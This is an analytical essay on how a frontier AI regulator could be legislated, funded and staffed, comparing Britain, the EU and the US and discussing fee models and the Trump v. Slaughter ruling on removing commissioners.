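The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report, which followed on 18 November, went into more detail about powers and recommended ways to fill ten gaps in British law. It called for statutory access to models, evidence of safety before release, mandatory incident reports, controls on how companies use models internally, a power to restrict or halt deployment, and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but said decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government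 accountable to Parliament. On this view, the institute would keep testing models while another public authority had the power to block their deployment. This separation would protect the institute's working relationship with companies, although they might still share less with it if its findings could lead to a ban.

Burnham took up some of these ideas on 30 November but did not promise a bill. Answering questions from Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, he proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. The independent experts doing the checks might work inside the companies, according to Byrne's transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham said that people at the leading developers had told him intervention was needed. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact"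 based on these principles in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law outright a week later. He told the BBC that a country that legislated alone might lose access to frontier models, and he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Byrne replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

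### How realistic is the fear of losing access?

Reynolds's fear is least justified where a law would only delay a model's release in Britain. If a developer earns $1 billion a year in profit from British customers and a review takes 60 days, the delay costs it about $160 million. Leaving the country would cost it the full $1 billion every year, so it would probably stay and release the model late. Leaving makes sense only if the law imposes costs that do not depend on the size of the market, for example by exposing the developer's secrets or setting a precedent that larger countries might copy.

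The institute's early access is less secure. Companies get some useful testing in return, but they can end the access without losing any British sales. That autumn they withheld new models for 17 days at the White House's request, even though Britain had no law for anyone to object to. The episode supports Reynolds's view that Britain depends on Washington, and it shows that avoiding legislation does not guarantee access. A statutory power would give Britain some leverage over companies that sell there, but it would be of little use if the US government ordered them to refuse access.

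### Why the EU legislated and Britain did not

Timing explains much of the difference. When ChatGPT made general-purpose models a political issue, the EU was already negotiating a bill and could add a chapter to it. Britain had no such bill, and its new government took office in July 2024, months before Trump won an election and began to oppose foreign rules on American technology companies. If the EU had started in 2025, a law on frontier models might have been much harder to pass.

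The two political systems also give opponents of a law different opportunities. In the EU, the Parliament could insist on keeping the model rules when three of the largest member states wanted to drop them. In Britain, an opponent has to persuade only a few ministers, because the government controls most of the Commons timetable and a bill that ministers do not want rarely becomes law, whatever committees recommend.

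A company has more to lose by leaving the EU, which has about 450 million people, than by leaving Britain, which has about 69 million. Despite the Act, OpenAI and Anthropic still sell their models in the EU, and both signed the code of practice. OpenAI said it had "collaborated closely" with the Commission on putting the Act into practice. Britain could not count on the same response, but the European experience makes a complete loss of access look less likely than Reynolds suggested.

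In the European Union, companies and friendly governments helped to turn some detailed rules into a code and won a delay for high-risk uses, but they did not stop binding duties on frontier models or the powers to enforce them. In Britain, companies may have achieved more with less visible effort. Ministers say they fear losing access to models, and companies can benefit from that fear without lobbying or making a threat. But ministers also fear the US government, which can cut off access even when the companies would rather keep it open. Actual or expected US pressure therefore explains the lack of a British bill at least as well as the companies' opposition does.

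## Who would pay for the regulator?

The governments that fund the testing bodies in Washington and London can withdraw the money. A regulator of frontier AI would need much more money than these bodies, because it would have to inspect companies and defend its decisions in court as well as test models. Its opponents could also weaken it by cutting its budget, without repealing the law that created it. The money could come from four sources, each of which would give different people power over the regulator.

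| Source of money | Who can cut it off | What it rewards | How opponents attack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature, or a government that declines to spend the money | Staying on good terms with ministers and budget committees | As a waste of taxpayers' money |
| Compulsory levy | Whoever approves the regulator's budget, and sometimes a court | Protecting the largest payers, if income rises with their revenue | As a tax, or as an unfair formula |
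| Fee for each review | Developers, by submitting fewer models | Finishing many reviews quickly | As an open-ended bill for delay |
| Voluntary contribution | The donor, at any time | Pleasing the donor | As a conflict of interest |

### What governments spend now

CAISI, the American testing body, gets $10 million a year. That is part of $55 million for AI research at its parent agency, NIST, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress urged full funding for this work. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill* quotes the budget agreement as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI, so the administration could spend less on CAISI and still keep to the agreement.

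ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth that of Britain's AI Security Institute, which implies the institute gets roughly $80 million a year. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million (about $161 million), probably over several years. The institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

CAISI can afford far fewer people. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American listed companies, spends about $325,000 a year per employee, judging by figures in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 30 people and leave nothing for computing power.

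Anthropic spends the equivalent of CAISI's $10 million budget in about an hour and a half. Its revenue and operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 imply costs of roughly $15 billion, or $163 million a day. The six large companies spent roughly $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter. At that pace, they would spend about $80 million a year, eight times CAISI's budget, though they lobby on much besides AI.

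Testing a model costs far less than training one, so a regulator doesn't need to match a developer's spending. But it has to compete with developers for the same few specialists.

### Annual appropriations

An appropriation is a sum that a legislature grants to an agency, usually for one year. With this funding, no company pays the regulator directly, and elected legislators have to defend the amount. But the regulator usually has to request money again each year, and its opponents need to persuade only a few members of a budget committee to change one line in a long bill.

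An agency can also lose money for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its next bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and does not mention CAISI. The two totals may not cover the same items, but a regulator inside NIST would have to compete with the agency's other work for the money left after any cut.

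The budget calendar is slow as well. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation from June 2026, shows NIST preparing its request for the fiscal year starting in October 2027 while Congress was still working on the budget for the year before. A regulator on that calendar would have to estimate the cost of testing models that nobody has designed yet.

British governments can reorganise departments quickly, which creates a different risk. When Andy Burnham's government abolished the department that housed the AI Security Institute, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", Computer Weekly reported.

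Few people in Washington openly oppose a larger budget for CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June, a House committee approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, because an authorisation only permits spending.

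OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. The company gives up little by asking, because CAISI cannot block a model. The funding also matters to OpenAI's proposed federal law, which would bind companies only as far as CAISI could meet its deadlines.

### Fees for each review

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges companies for most of its costs. Its budget for the 2026 fiscal year is $971.5 million, according to the agency's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Taxpayers cover $152.6 million of this, mainly for work that does not serve particular licence holders, and companies pay nearly all the rest. Fees for specific services, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant, raise $188.2 million. The NRC bills much of this work by the hour, and the 2026 rule raised the hourly rate from $318 to $337. Annual fees raise another $630.6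 million. The annual fee for an operating power reactor is about $5.6 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*.

Congress still sets the NRC's budget, and the fees only repay it. The fees spare taxpayers most of the cost, but a hostile Congress could still cut the agency's budget.

Staff cuts at an agency funded by company fees can raise the companies' bills. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets its hourly rate by dividing the costs the rate must cover, $788.9 million in 2026, by the 2.34 million hours that staff will spend directly on its main work. The number of those staff fell by about 121, mostly through government resignation schemes. The rate rose by 5.9% because nearly the same overheads were spread over fewer hours.

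Companies may suspect that a regulator that bills by the hour profits from taking longer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't gain much from slow reviews, because higher service fees reduce its annual fees and leave its total income the same. But the applicant pays more. President Trump therefore ordered the NRC in 2025 to adopt fixed deadlines, with caps on fees to enforce them. The caps took effect in August 2026, and the NRC has left the deadlines to a later rule. Applicants will know in advance the most they could pay, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. Once a review reaches its cap, the applicant stops paying for extra hours, which gives the regulator a reason to finish sooner but also gives an examiner with unresolved doubts a reason to stop looking.

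The FDA, the American medicines regulator, has charged companies fees and set itself review deadlines since 1992. In the 2026 fiscal year, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug with clinical data. In return, the FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. For novel drugs, these periods start after an initial 60-day check. Fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on regulating human medicines.

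The law that allows these fees expires every five years, next in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its deadlines with the industry, which gives companies a regular chance to bargain over how their regulator works. The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress also appropriates a minimum amount, so that legislators cannot simply replace taxes with fees.

The deadlines shortened waits, but their effect on safety is disputed. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated that faster approvals saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that any extra safety problems took away at most about 56,000. But in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA approved unusually many drugs in the two months before their deadlines. Those drugs later had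 more safety withdrawals and serious new warnings than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data behind this finding.

Both results could be right, since faster approval can help patients overall even though rushed decisions let some bad drugs through. The balance might be worse for frontier AI. The FDA can take a harmful drug off the market before most patients have used it, but a single dangerous model could do more harm than releasing many safe ones a month earlier would prevent.

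Income from review fees is also unsteady. In the earlier example, eight companies submit four models a year each, so a regulator that costs $200 million a year would have to charge $6.25 million for each of the 32 reviews. If the companies combined some releases and submitted only 20 models, the regulator would collect $75 million less. It would also earn nothing for investigating an accident or checking how a company guards its model weights. The NRC's annual fees, which make up about three-quarters of what companies pay it, avoid both problems.

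### A compulsory levy

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created to supervise audit firms after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, gets most of its money from the accounting support fee. The fee will raise $306 million of the board's $362.1 million budget for 2026, according to Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*. Listed companies pay $280.3 million of the fee and stockbrokers pay the rest, while the audit firms pay none of it. A listed company can hardly refuse, because an auditor may not normally approve the accounts of a company whose fee is overdue. A law on AI could copy this by making payment a condition of reviewing a developer's next model.

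The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), not Congress, votes on the PCAOB's budget. In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget 9.4% lower and a fee 18.4% lower than the year before. It also cut the chair's pay by 52% and that of the other board members by 42%, according to CFO Dive. The board expected to have 817 staff by the end of the year, 47 fewer than at the start.

The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, called the agency's oversight of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) "a crucial check" and said the fee that funds the board "functions as a tax", according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). The fee has therefore only moved control of the board's budget from Congress to SEC commissioners, whom the president appoints. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of Congress, has also faced budget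 fights.

The European Commission charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services. Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025).

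The dispute was about how the Commission had counted each platform's monthly users, which affected the platform's fee. SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees* explains that the method was an essential part of the calculation, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act. A delegated act is a general rule that the European Parliament or the national governments can veto. The Commission had instead attached the method to its decisions on individual companies.

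The court found no error in Meta and TikTok's duty to pay the fee, and it kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after its judgments became final so that the Commission could correct the method (Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025)). Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024. If the court had cancelled the fees at once, the Commission could have drawn on the EU's general budget. A new regulator that depended on a levy would need a reserve to survive an immediate cancellation.

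Meta and TikTok also complained that the formula burdened profitable companies and exempted loss-making rivals with many users, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. EU law caps each fee at 0.05% of worldwide net income. Such a cap would work badly for frontier AI, because a developer that spends all its revenue on computing power has no net income and would pay nothing, however powerful its models.

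New York could soon test industry funding in the United States. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets a new state office charge large developers for its costs, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Splitting $200 million among five developers

Suppose Congress creates a regulator that costs $200 million a year. This is twice what the draft Great American AI Act would authorise for CAISI, a little over half the PCAOB's budget and about a fifth of the NRC's. Five hypothetical developers have to pay for it. Developer A earns about what Anthropic would in a year at its third-quarter pace, while Developer E has only just reached the frontier.

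| Developer | Yearly AI revenue | Share of the five's computing power | Bill in equal shares | Bill by revenue | Bill by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $70 billion | 25% | $40 million | $70 million | $50 million |
| B | $60 billion | 25% | $40 million | $60 million | $50 million |
| C | $40 billion | 30% | $40 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| D | $26 billion | 18% | $40 million | $26 million | $36 million |
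| E | $4 billion | 2% | $40 million | $4 million | $4 million |

Equal shares are the simplest to calculate but the hardest on newcomers, since E would pay 1% of its revenue and A less than 0.06%. A levy proportional to revenue would cost every company 0.1% of its revenue. Listed companies already publish audited revenue, but officials would have to decide how much of a search engine's advertising income counts as AI revenue, and the European case suggests that companies would challenge that decision in court.

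A fee based on computing power would match the regulator's concerns more closely, since most laws on frontier AI use computing power to define which models they cover. But outsiders cannot easily measure it, and a company could lower its fee by training more efficiently without making its models any safer.

The next table shows what happens if the largest payer withholds its share, and how much more the other four would pay if the law made them cover the gap.

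| Basis of the levy | Largest payer | Money the regulator loses | Rise in each remaining bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Any of the five | $40 million (20%) | 25% |
| Revenue | A | $70 million (35%) | 54% |
| Computing power | C | $60 million (30%) | 43% |

If the regulator spent as much per employee as the PCAOB does, and the same three-quarters of its budget on staff, it could employ about 460 people, or about 300 without A's $70 million. A reserve of $100 million would replace A's payments for 17 months, which might be long enough to win a lawsuit. The regulator could also refuse to review A's next model until A paid. In the earlier example, a 60-day delay cost a developer $2 billion, so A would be foolish to withhold $70 million for long.

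Leaving the market to avoid the levy would make even less sense, because A would lose far more in sales than it saved. But a large payer can disappear for other reasons, such as a merger. If A merged with B, the new company would pay $130 million under a revenue-based levy, or 65% of the budget.

Dependence on A could also affect the regulator's decisions. Suppose the law fixes the rate at 0.1% of revenue, and A's revenue halves after the regulator takes its main model off the market. The regulator then loses $35 million a year unless A's customers move to the other four developers. A law that fixes the total at $200 million avoids this problem, because the other developers' bills rise when A's falls. Those developers would object to paying more, though they would probably have gained some of A's customers.

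These levies are too small to explain much opposition. A's $70 million is about 1% of the adjusted operating profit Anthropic would make in a year at its third-quarter pace. A large developer that fights such a levy is probably more worried about what the regulator would do with the money.

### Voluntary contributions

In October 2026 Britain announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The government is contributing £100 million, so the two companies could provide two-thirds of the announced resources. They would probably spend less than £200 million to supply the credits, because they set the prices of their own models.

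This is a reasonable gift to a research laboratory, which needs the models for its work. Contributions can also arrive quickly, without a new law. But they would be much riskier for a regulator that had to judge its donors' products. Even without threats, the staff would know which findings might end the support. Start-ups that gave nothing could also suspect the regulator of favouring its donors.

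The AI Security Institute already depends on a voluntary contribution in kind from developers, who give it early access to their models. This access was interrupted for 17 days at the White House's request, which shows that someone other than the donor can also cut off such support.

### Keeping industry money away from the standards

The Council on Foreign Relations' essay of July 2026 suggests separating three jobs from the outset, in both structure and funding: writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", building the testing infrastructure, and evaluating models. Only neutral, non-industry money would fund the specifications. Companies would pay for shared testing infrastructure that every evaluator could use, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks.

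Funding standards separately from testing makes financial sense. Writing standards mostly takes people, while testing large models also takes expensive computing power. If standards needed only $20 million of a $200 million budget, taxpayers could pay for the work where a funder's influence matters most without covering the full cost of oversight.

Neutral funders are hard to find, however. Public funding would again depend on the yearly budget fight, and charitable foundations have their own views on AI. The choice of testing equipment can also affect what evaluators learn. If companies paid for good tests of hacking ability but not of whether a model deceives its users, evaluators would learn more about hacking, whatever the standards required. Public officials would therefore need to decide which equipment to build.

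In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), Cass Sunstein is more open to industry funding. Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw the review of federal regulations in the Obama White House, wants a commission that could make rules and fine companies. In his ninth design note, he suggests that the law might require AI companies to fund the commission, but adds, "This is not clear."

The two proposals conflict, because Sunstein's commission could write rules with the industry's money. Whether that is dangerous depends on how much control the companies have over their payments. Companies that fund the NRC or the PCAOB cannot lawfully pay less when they dislike a decision. Drug companies have more influence over the FDA because its fees expire every five years and the companies help negotiate the renewal. A permanent levy with a fixed total would leave no renewal to negotiate, but politicians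 could still change the law, and whoever ran the commission would decide how to spend the money.

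## Who would choose the commissioners, and who could dismiss them?

The people who run a regulator decide which companies to investigate and how far to press them, so anyone who can appoint or dismiss those people can influence those decisions. *Designing Agency Independence* (Metzger 2011) points out that the right structure depends on what the agency should be independent from. A regulator of frontier AI would need protection both from politicians who might use it to reward or punish companies and from the companies themselves. The traditional American design protects mainly against politicians, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down its most important part.

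### The traditional commission

Congress began creating independent commissions in the 1880s. Piper counts 33 full-time federal boards and commissions in *Dismantling Independence*. Of these, 23 have some rule on party balance and 17 have limits on the president's power to dismiss members.

The full design has five parts. Several members share each decision, so no official can act alone. They serve fixed terms that end in different years and usually last longer than a president's four-year term, so a new president inherits most of the commission. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a progressive legal group, adds that long terms give members time to build expertise. A party-balance rule typically limits each party to a bare majority of seats, so some members have a reason to object. The Senate must confirm each member and can reject friends of the president who are unqualified. Finally,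 the president can dismiss a member only for misconduct or neglect (for-cause removal), so members can vote against the president's wishes without losing their jobs.

Suppose a new president faces a five-member commission with three members from the other party, and one term ends each year. The majority can change on the first day if the president can dismiss members at will, but it may not change until the third year if the president can dismiss them only for cause.

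Some of these rules did affect who sat on commissions. *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), by the law professors Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel, found that members from the opposition party tend to share their own party's views rather than those of the president who appointed them. But the design worked less well in practice than in theory. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) studied 684 current and former commissioners at 11 agencies and found that members increasingly left early in their terms. Chairs, whom the president usually picks, had also taken control of staff and decisions from the other members.

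### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, has five seats with seven-year terms. In March 2025 President Trump fired its two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds for removal the law allowed. Slaughter sued. The lower courts sided with her because the Supreme Court had upheld the same limit on firing FTC commissioners in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

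On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss at will the officials who exercise it. *Humphrey's Executor* had treated the FTC's powers as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that an agency exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them in court. He also argued that voters need to know whom to blame, and that commissions shielded from the president often become more dependent on Congress.

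Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that Congress had relied on the old rule for 90 years in creating dozens of agencies. She also warned that the other protections are much weaker without for-cause removal. A president can get around party balance by firing everyone from the other party, and can end any fixed term early.

Piper reports that Trump removed the three Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission in May 2025 and nominated no replacements. One of the two Republicans then resigned, leaving one commissioner in charge of an agency designed to have five.

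The ruling may apply to a regulator's staff as well as its leaders. Metzger told the ABA Journal that the opinion's broad language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The Court did not decide that question, but a president who could dismiss an AI regulator's testers might be able to influence the regulator without dismissing its commissioners.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

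On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court protected the members of one agency, the Federal Reserve, which sets American interest rates. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court left her in office while her lawsuit continues, because Trump had not given her proper notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it. The Court did not decide whether the allegations would justify her removal.

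The Supreme Court did hold, by five votes to four, that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors from dismissal at will. Roberts relied on history, seeing the Federal Reserve as the successor to the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and kept largely free of presidential control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes this as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*.

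Supporters of an AI regulator could argue that safety decisions need as much independence from politics as decisions about interest rates. That may be a good policy argument, but it probably won't persuade the current Supreme Court, because no early Congress created anything that resembles a regulator of AI models.

### What Congress can still require

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several ways Congress can still limit a president's control. The table adds how a president might respond to each one.

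| Safeguard | Can Congress still require it? | What a president could do |
|---|---|---|
| Several members | Yes | Dismiss most of them |
| Fixed, staggered terms | Yes | End a term early |
| Party balance | Probably; the Court did not rule on it | Dismiss the other party's members and nominate nobody |
| Senate confirmation | Yes | Leave seats empty |
| A quorum, or more than a simple majority of votes | Yes | Leave the commission unable to act |
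| Published procedures and review by courts | Yes | Act anyway and defend the decision in court |
| For-cause removal | Not for leaders with powers like the FTC's; the Federal Reserve is the exception | Dismiss them at will |

Voting rules can only stop a commission from acting. If a commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other party, and every decision needs four votes, the president can prevent it from deciding anything by dismissing the two opposition members. If developers may release a model unless the commission objects, the dismissals would leave them all free to do so, which companies that dislike the regulator would welcome. Those companies would dread the dismissals if developers needed the commission's approval first, because no one could then release anything.

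This kind of deadlock could realistically happen. Piper notes that after Trump dismissed members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, both boards went several months without enough members to decide cases.

Congress might be able to protect the leaders of a body that only tests models and reports what it finds from dismissal. Roberts noted that not every office comes with executive power, and cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform. But Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and cannot fine anyone, among the agencies likely to come under presidential control. So a testing body's independence would remain in doubt until a court ruled on it.

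### Sunstein's commission after the ruling

Cass Sunstein knew about the decision when he proposed his AI Regulatory Commission in September. He would like it to have five members, including a chair. He thinks there is a good argument for making them independent, but that Congress probably lacks the power to do so.

The president could almost certainly dismiss the commission's members at will because of the powers proposed for it. The commission would investigate companies, require regular reports, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders. It might also license developers. Binding rules and penalties are close to the powers that led the Court to classify the FTC as executive, and the Federal Reserve's history would not support an exception for the commission.

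If Congress wrote for-cause removal into the law anyway, a court would probably strike down that clause and keep the rest, as the Supreme Court has done with other agencies. That would leave a powerful regulator under presidential control, which legislators might not have voted for. They could add a clause cancelling the commission's main powers if a court struck down the removal protection. But then a company, or a president who disliked the commission, could disable it by winning one lawsuit.

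Sunstein's fallback is a public promise by the president to dismiss members only for cause. He admits that nobody could enforce it. The promise might restrain the president who made it, but it would not bind the next one. Still, such customs can last. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter*, noted that the law never explicitly protected members of the SEC, the securities regulator, yet in practice they had generally been independent. But by the time of Piper's count, the SEC had no Democratic members.

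The emergency power would need the most protection. Sunstein wants the commission to be able to act against "imminent or catastrophic threats", probably with review by the courts. A president could threaten to dismiss members unless they used that power against a disfavoured company or spared a favoured one. Courts could more easily correct the first abuse, because the company would sue. If the commission failed to act, the public might never learn that it had considered an order.

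### A standards board modelled on accounting

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would avoid presidential control by keeping the main body outside government. He wants a written standard for frontier developers and independent auditors to check that each company meets it. He models the body on the board that writes international accounting standards.

Accountants' professional bodies founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in London in 1973 and ran it for a quarter of a century as what one account calls a club. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the International Accounting Standards Board replaced it. The new board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Companies and accounting firms could contribute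 to the foundation without paying any member directly. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over appointments but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

Under the foundation's constitution, the authorities approve its trustees, and the trustees choose the board. Gadinis describes the veto as covering who sits on the board, but public control is less direct than that, and the choice of trustees matters more. An AI foundation whose trustees came mainly from developers could appoint board members sympathetic to those developers without paying them improperly.

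The American equivalent, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), has a similar structure. Bloomberg Law's *Accounting Body Selects Two New Leaders With More Changes Coming* (2025) reports that FASB's parent foundation chose a lawyer from Sullivan & Cromwell to chair its trustees and a former JPMorgan Chase executive to run it. Both may be excellent choices, but the standards affect the clients or accounts of the firms they came from.

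Governments also have influence over these boards beyond a veto. 24/7 Wall St.'s *A Camel’s Nose Under A Tent* (2007) describes how the SEC rejected a list of candidates and obtained the right to nominate its own and interview finalists for FASB. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* (2025) reports that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, threatened to reconsider letting foreign companies use the international standards in the United States, because he thought work on climate reporting was distracting the foundation. Thomson Reuters reported on a provision tied to the SEC's budget that could defund FASB, which one specialist called unprecedented. A president who could not dismiss the members of an AI standards board could still threaten to stop recognising its standards.

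A regulator set up as a private body can still face constitutional limits on how its members are dismissed. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the audit regulator, as a non-profit corporation whose members the SEC could dismiss only for cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), the Supreme Court assumed that the president could also dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause, and held that the two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck out the board members' protection and let the board continue. An AI board that exercised government power would probably face the same objection.

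A regulator that the government does not appoint could face a constitutional challenge. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, is unconstitutional because it enforces federal law without properly appointed officers. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made that argument in a court case, and the Supreme Court has not accepted it. Courts have generally allowed private bodies to help an agency that can overrule them. But in 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

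A board that only wrote standards would be less open to challenge, since legislators often adopt private standards, such as building codes. But somebody would have to make its AI standards compulsory. If a federal agency did, the decision would return to officials whom the president can dismiss. States could do it instead, unless Congress overrode their laws.

Other supporters of private oversight accept that politicians must take the final decisions. *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* proposes that accredited private organisations measure what models can do, while elected governments decide how safe is safe enough. Its author, Freedman, runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such organisations. A reader objected that nothing in the plan would make an administration respect a measurement it disliked. The objection is fair, although public measurements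 would at least make a false justification easier to expose.

Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, makes the more modest claim that long contracts for auditors, with a formal process for ending them, could provide "a partial buffer" against political pressure. An official could refuse to renew a contract but could not dismiss the auditor overnight. The same protection would make it harder to remove an auditor who was too close to the companies.

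### State commissions and European authorities

*Slaughter* concerns the US president's powers, so it does not stop a state from protecting its own regulators. California's constitution gives members of the state's Public Utilities Commission staggered six-year terms. The governor appoints the commissioners with the state Senate's consent but cannot dismiss them. Only the legislature can dismiss them, by a two-thirds vote in each house, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption.

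That protection did not prevent close ties between the commission and the companies it regulated. Michael Peevey, a former president of the utility Southern California Edison, led the commission for 12 years. He left at the end of 2014 after emails revealed private dealings between the commission and another utility, PG&E. California's new commission on AI auditing standards is appointed differently, with the governor choosing only five of its seven members, but it cannot inspect developers.

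EU law requires national data protection authorities to be completely independent, and a government may dismiss their members only for serious misconduct or because they no longer qualify for the job. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early. The AI Act did not extend these protections to the AI Office, whose head is an official of the European Commission. The Commission's members must be independent of national governments, and the European Parliament can force them all to resign together, but they still have to weigh AI enforcement against trade and industrial policy.

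Britain gives ministers more direct influence. In January 2025 the government pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, Marcus Bokkerink, as part of a drive for economic growth. His interim replacement was Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Amazon sells cloud computing, a market the authority was then investigating. The government did not need a new law to replace the chair, and the authority kept all its formal powers.

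### Independence from the industry

A commissioner whom the president cannot dismiss may still favour the companies. William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 case, had close connections with lumber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation, as Gorsuch recounted in *Slaughter*. President Franklin Roosevelt fired him because he wanted someone more sympathetic to his economic programme. Humphrey died before the Court ruled the dismissal unlawful, but the ruling protected later commissioners, whatever their ties to industry.

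In AI, the problem starts with how few people are qualified. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American testing institute in 2024, had worked at OpenAI and had been a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board, a role he resigned before taking the job. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025. Neither move shows that the institute favoured a company. But a rule barring everyone with past ties to a developer would have excluded Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in the field.

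Current shareholdings are easier to regulate than past jobs. A commissioner who owned $20 million of shares in a developer would lose $200,000, roughly a year's salary at a federal commission, if a decision to delay the developer's model lowered the share price by 1%. American law generally makes it a crime for officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances, but it allows waivers. It also lets officials who sell assets to avoid a conflict postpone tax on their gains. Shares in an unlisted company can be hard to sell quickly, so an appointee might have to stay out of some decisions until they were sold.

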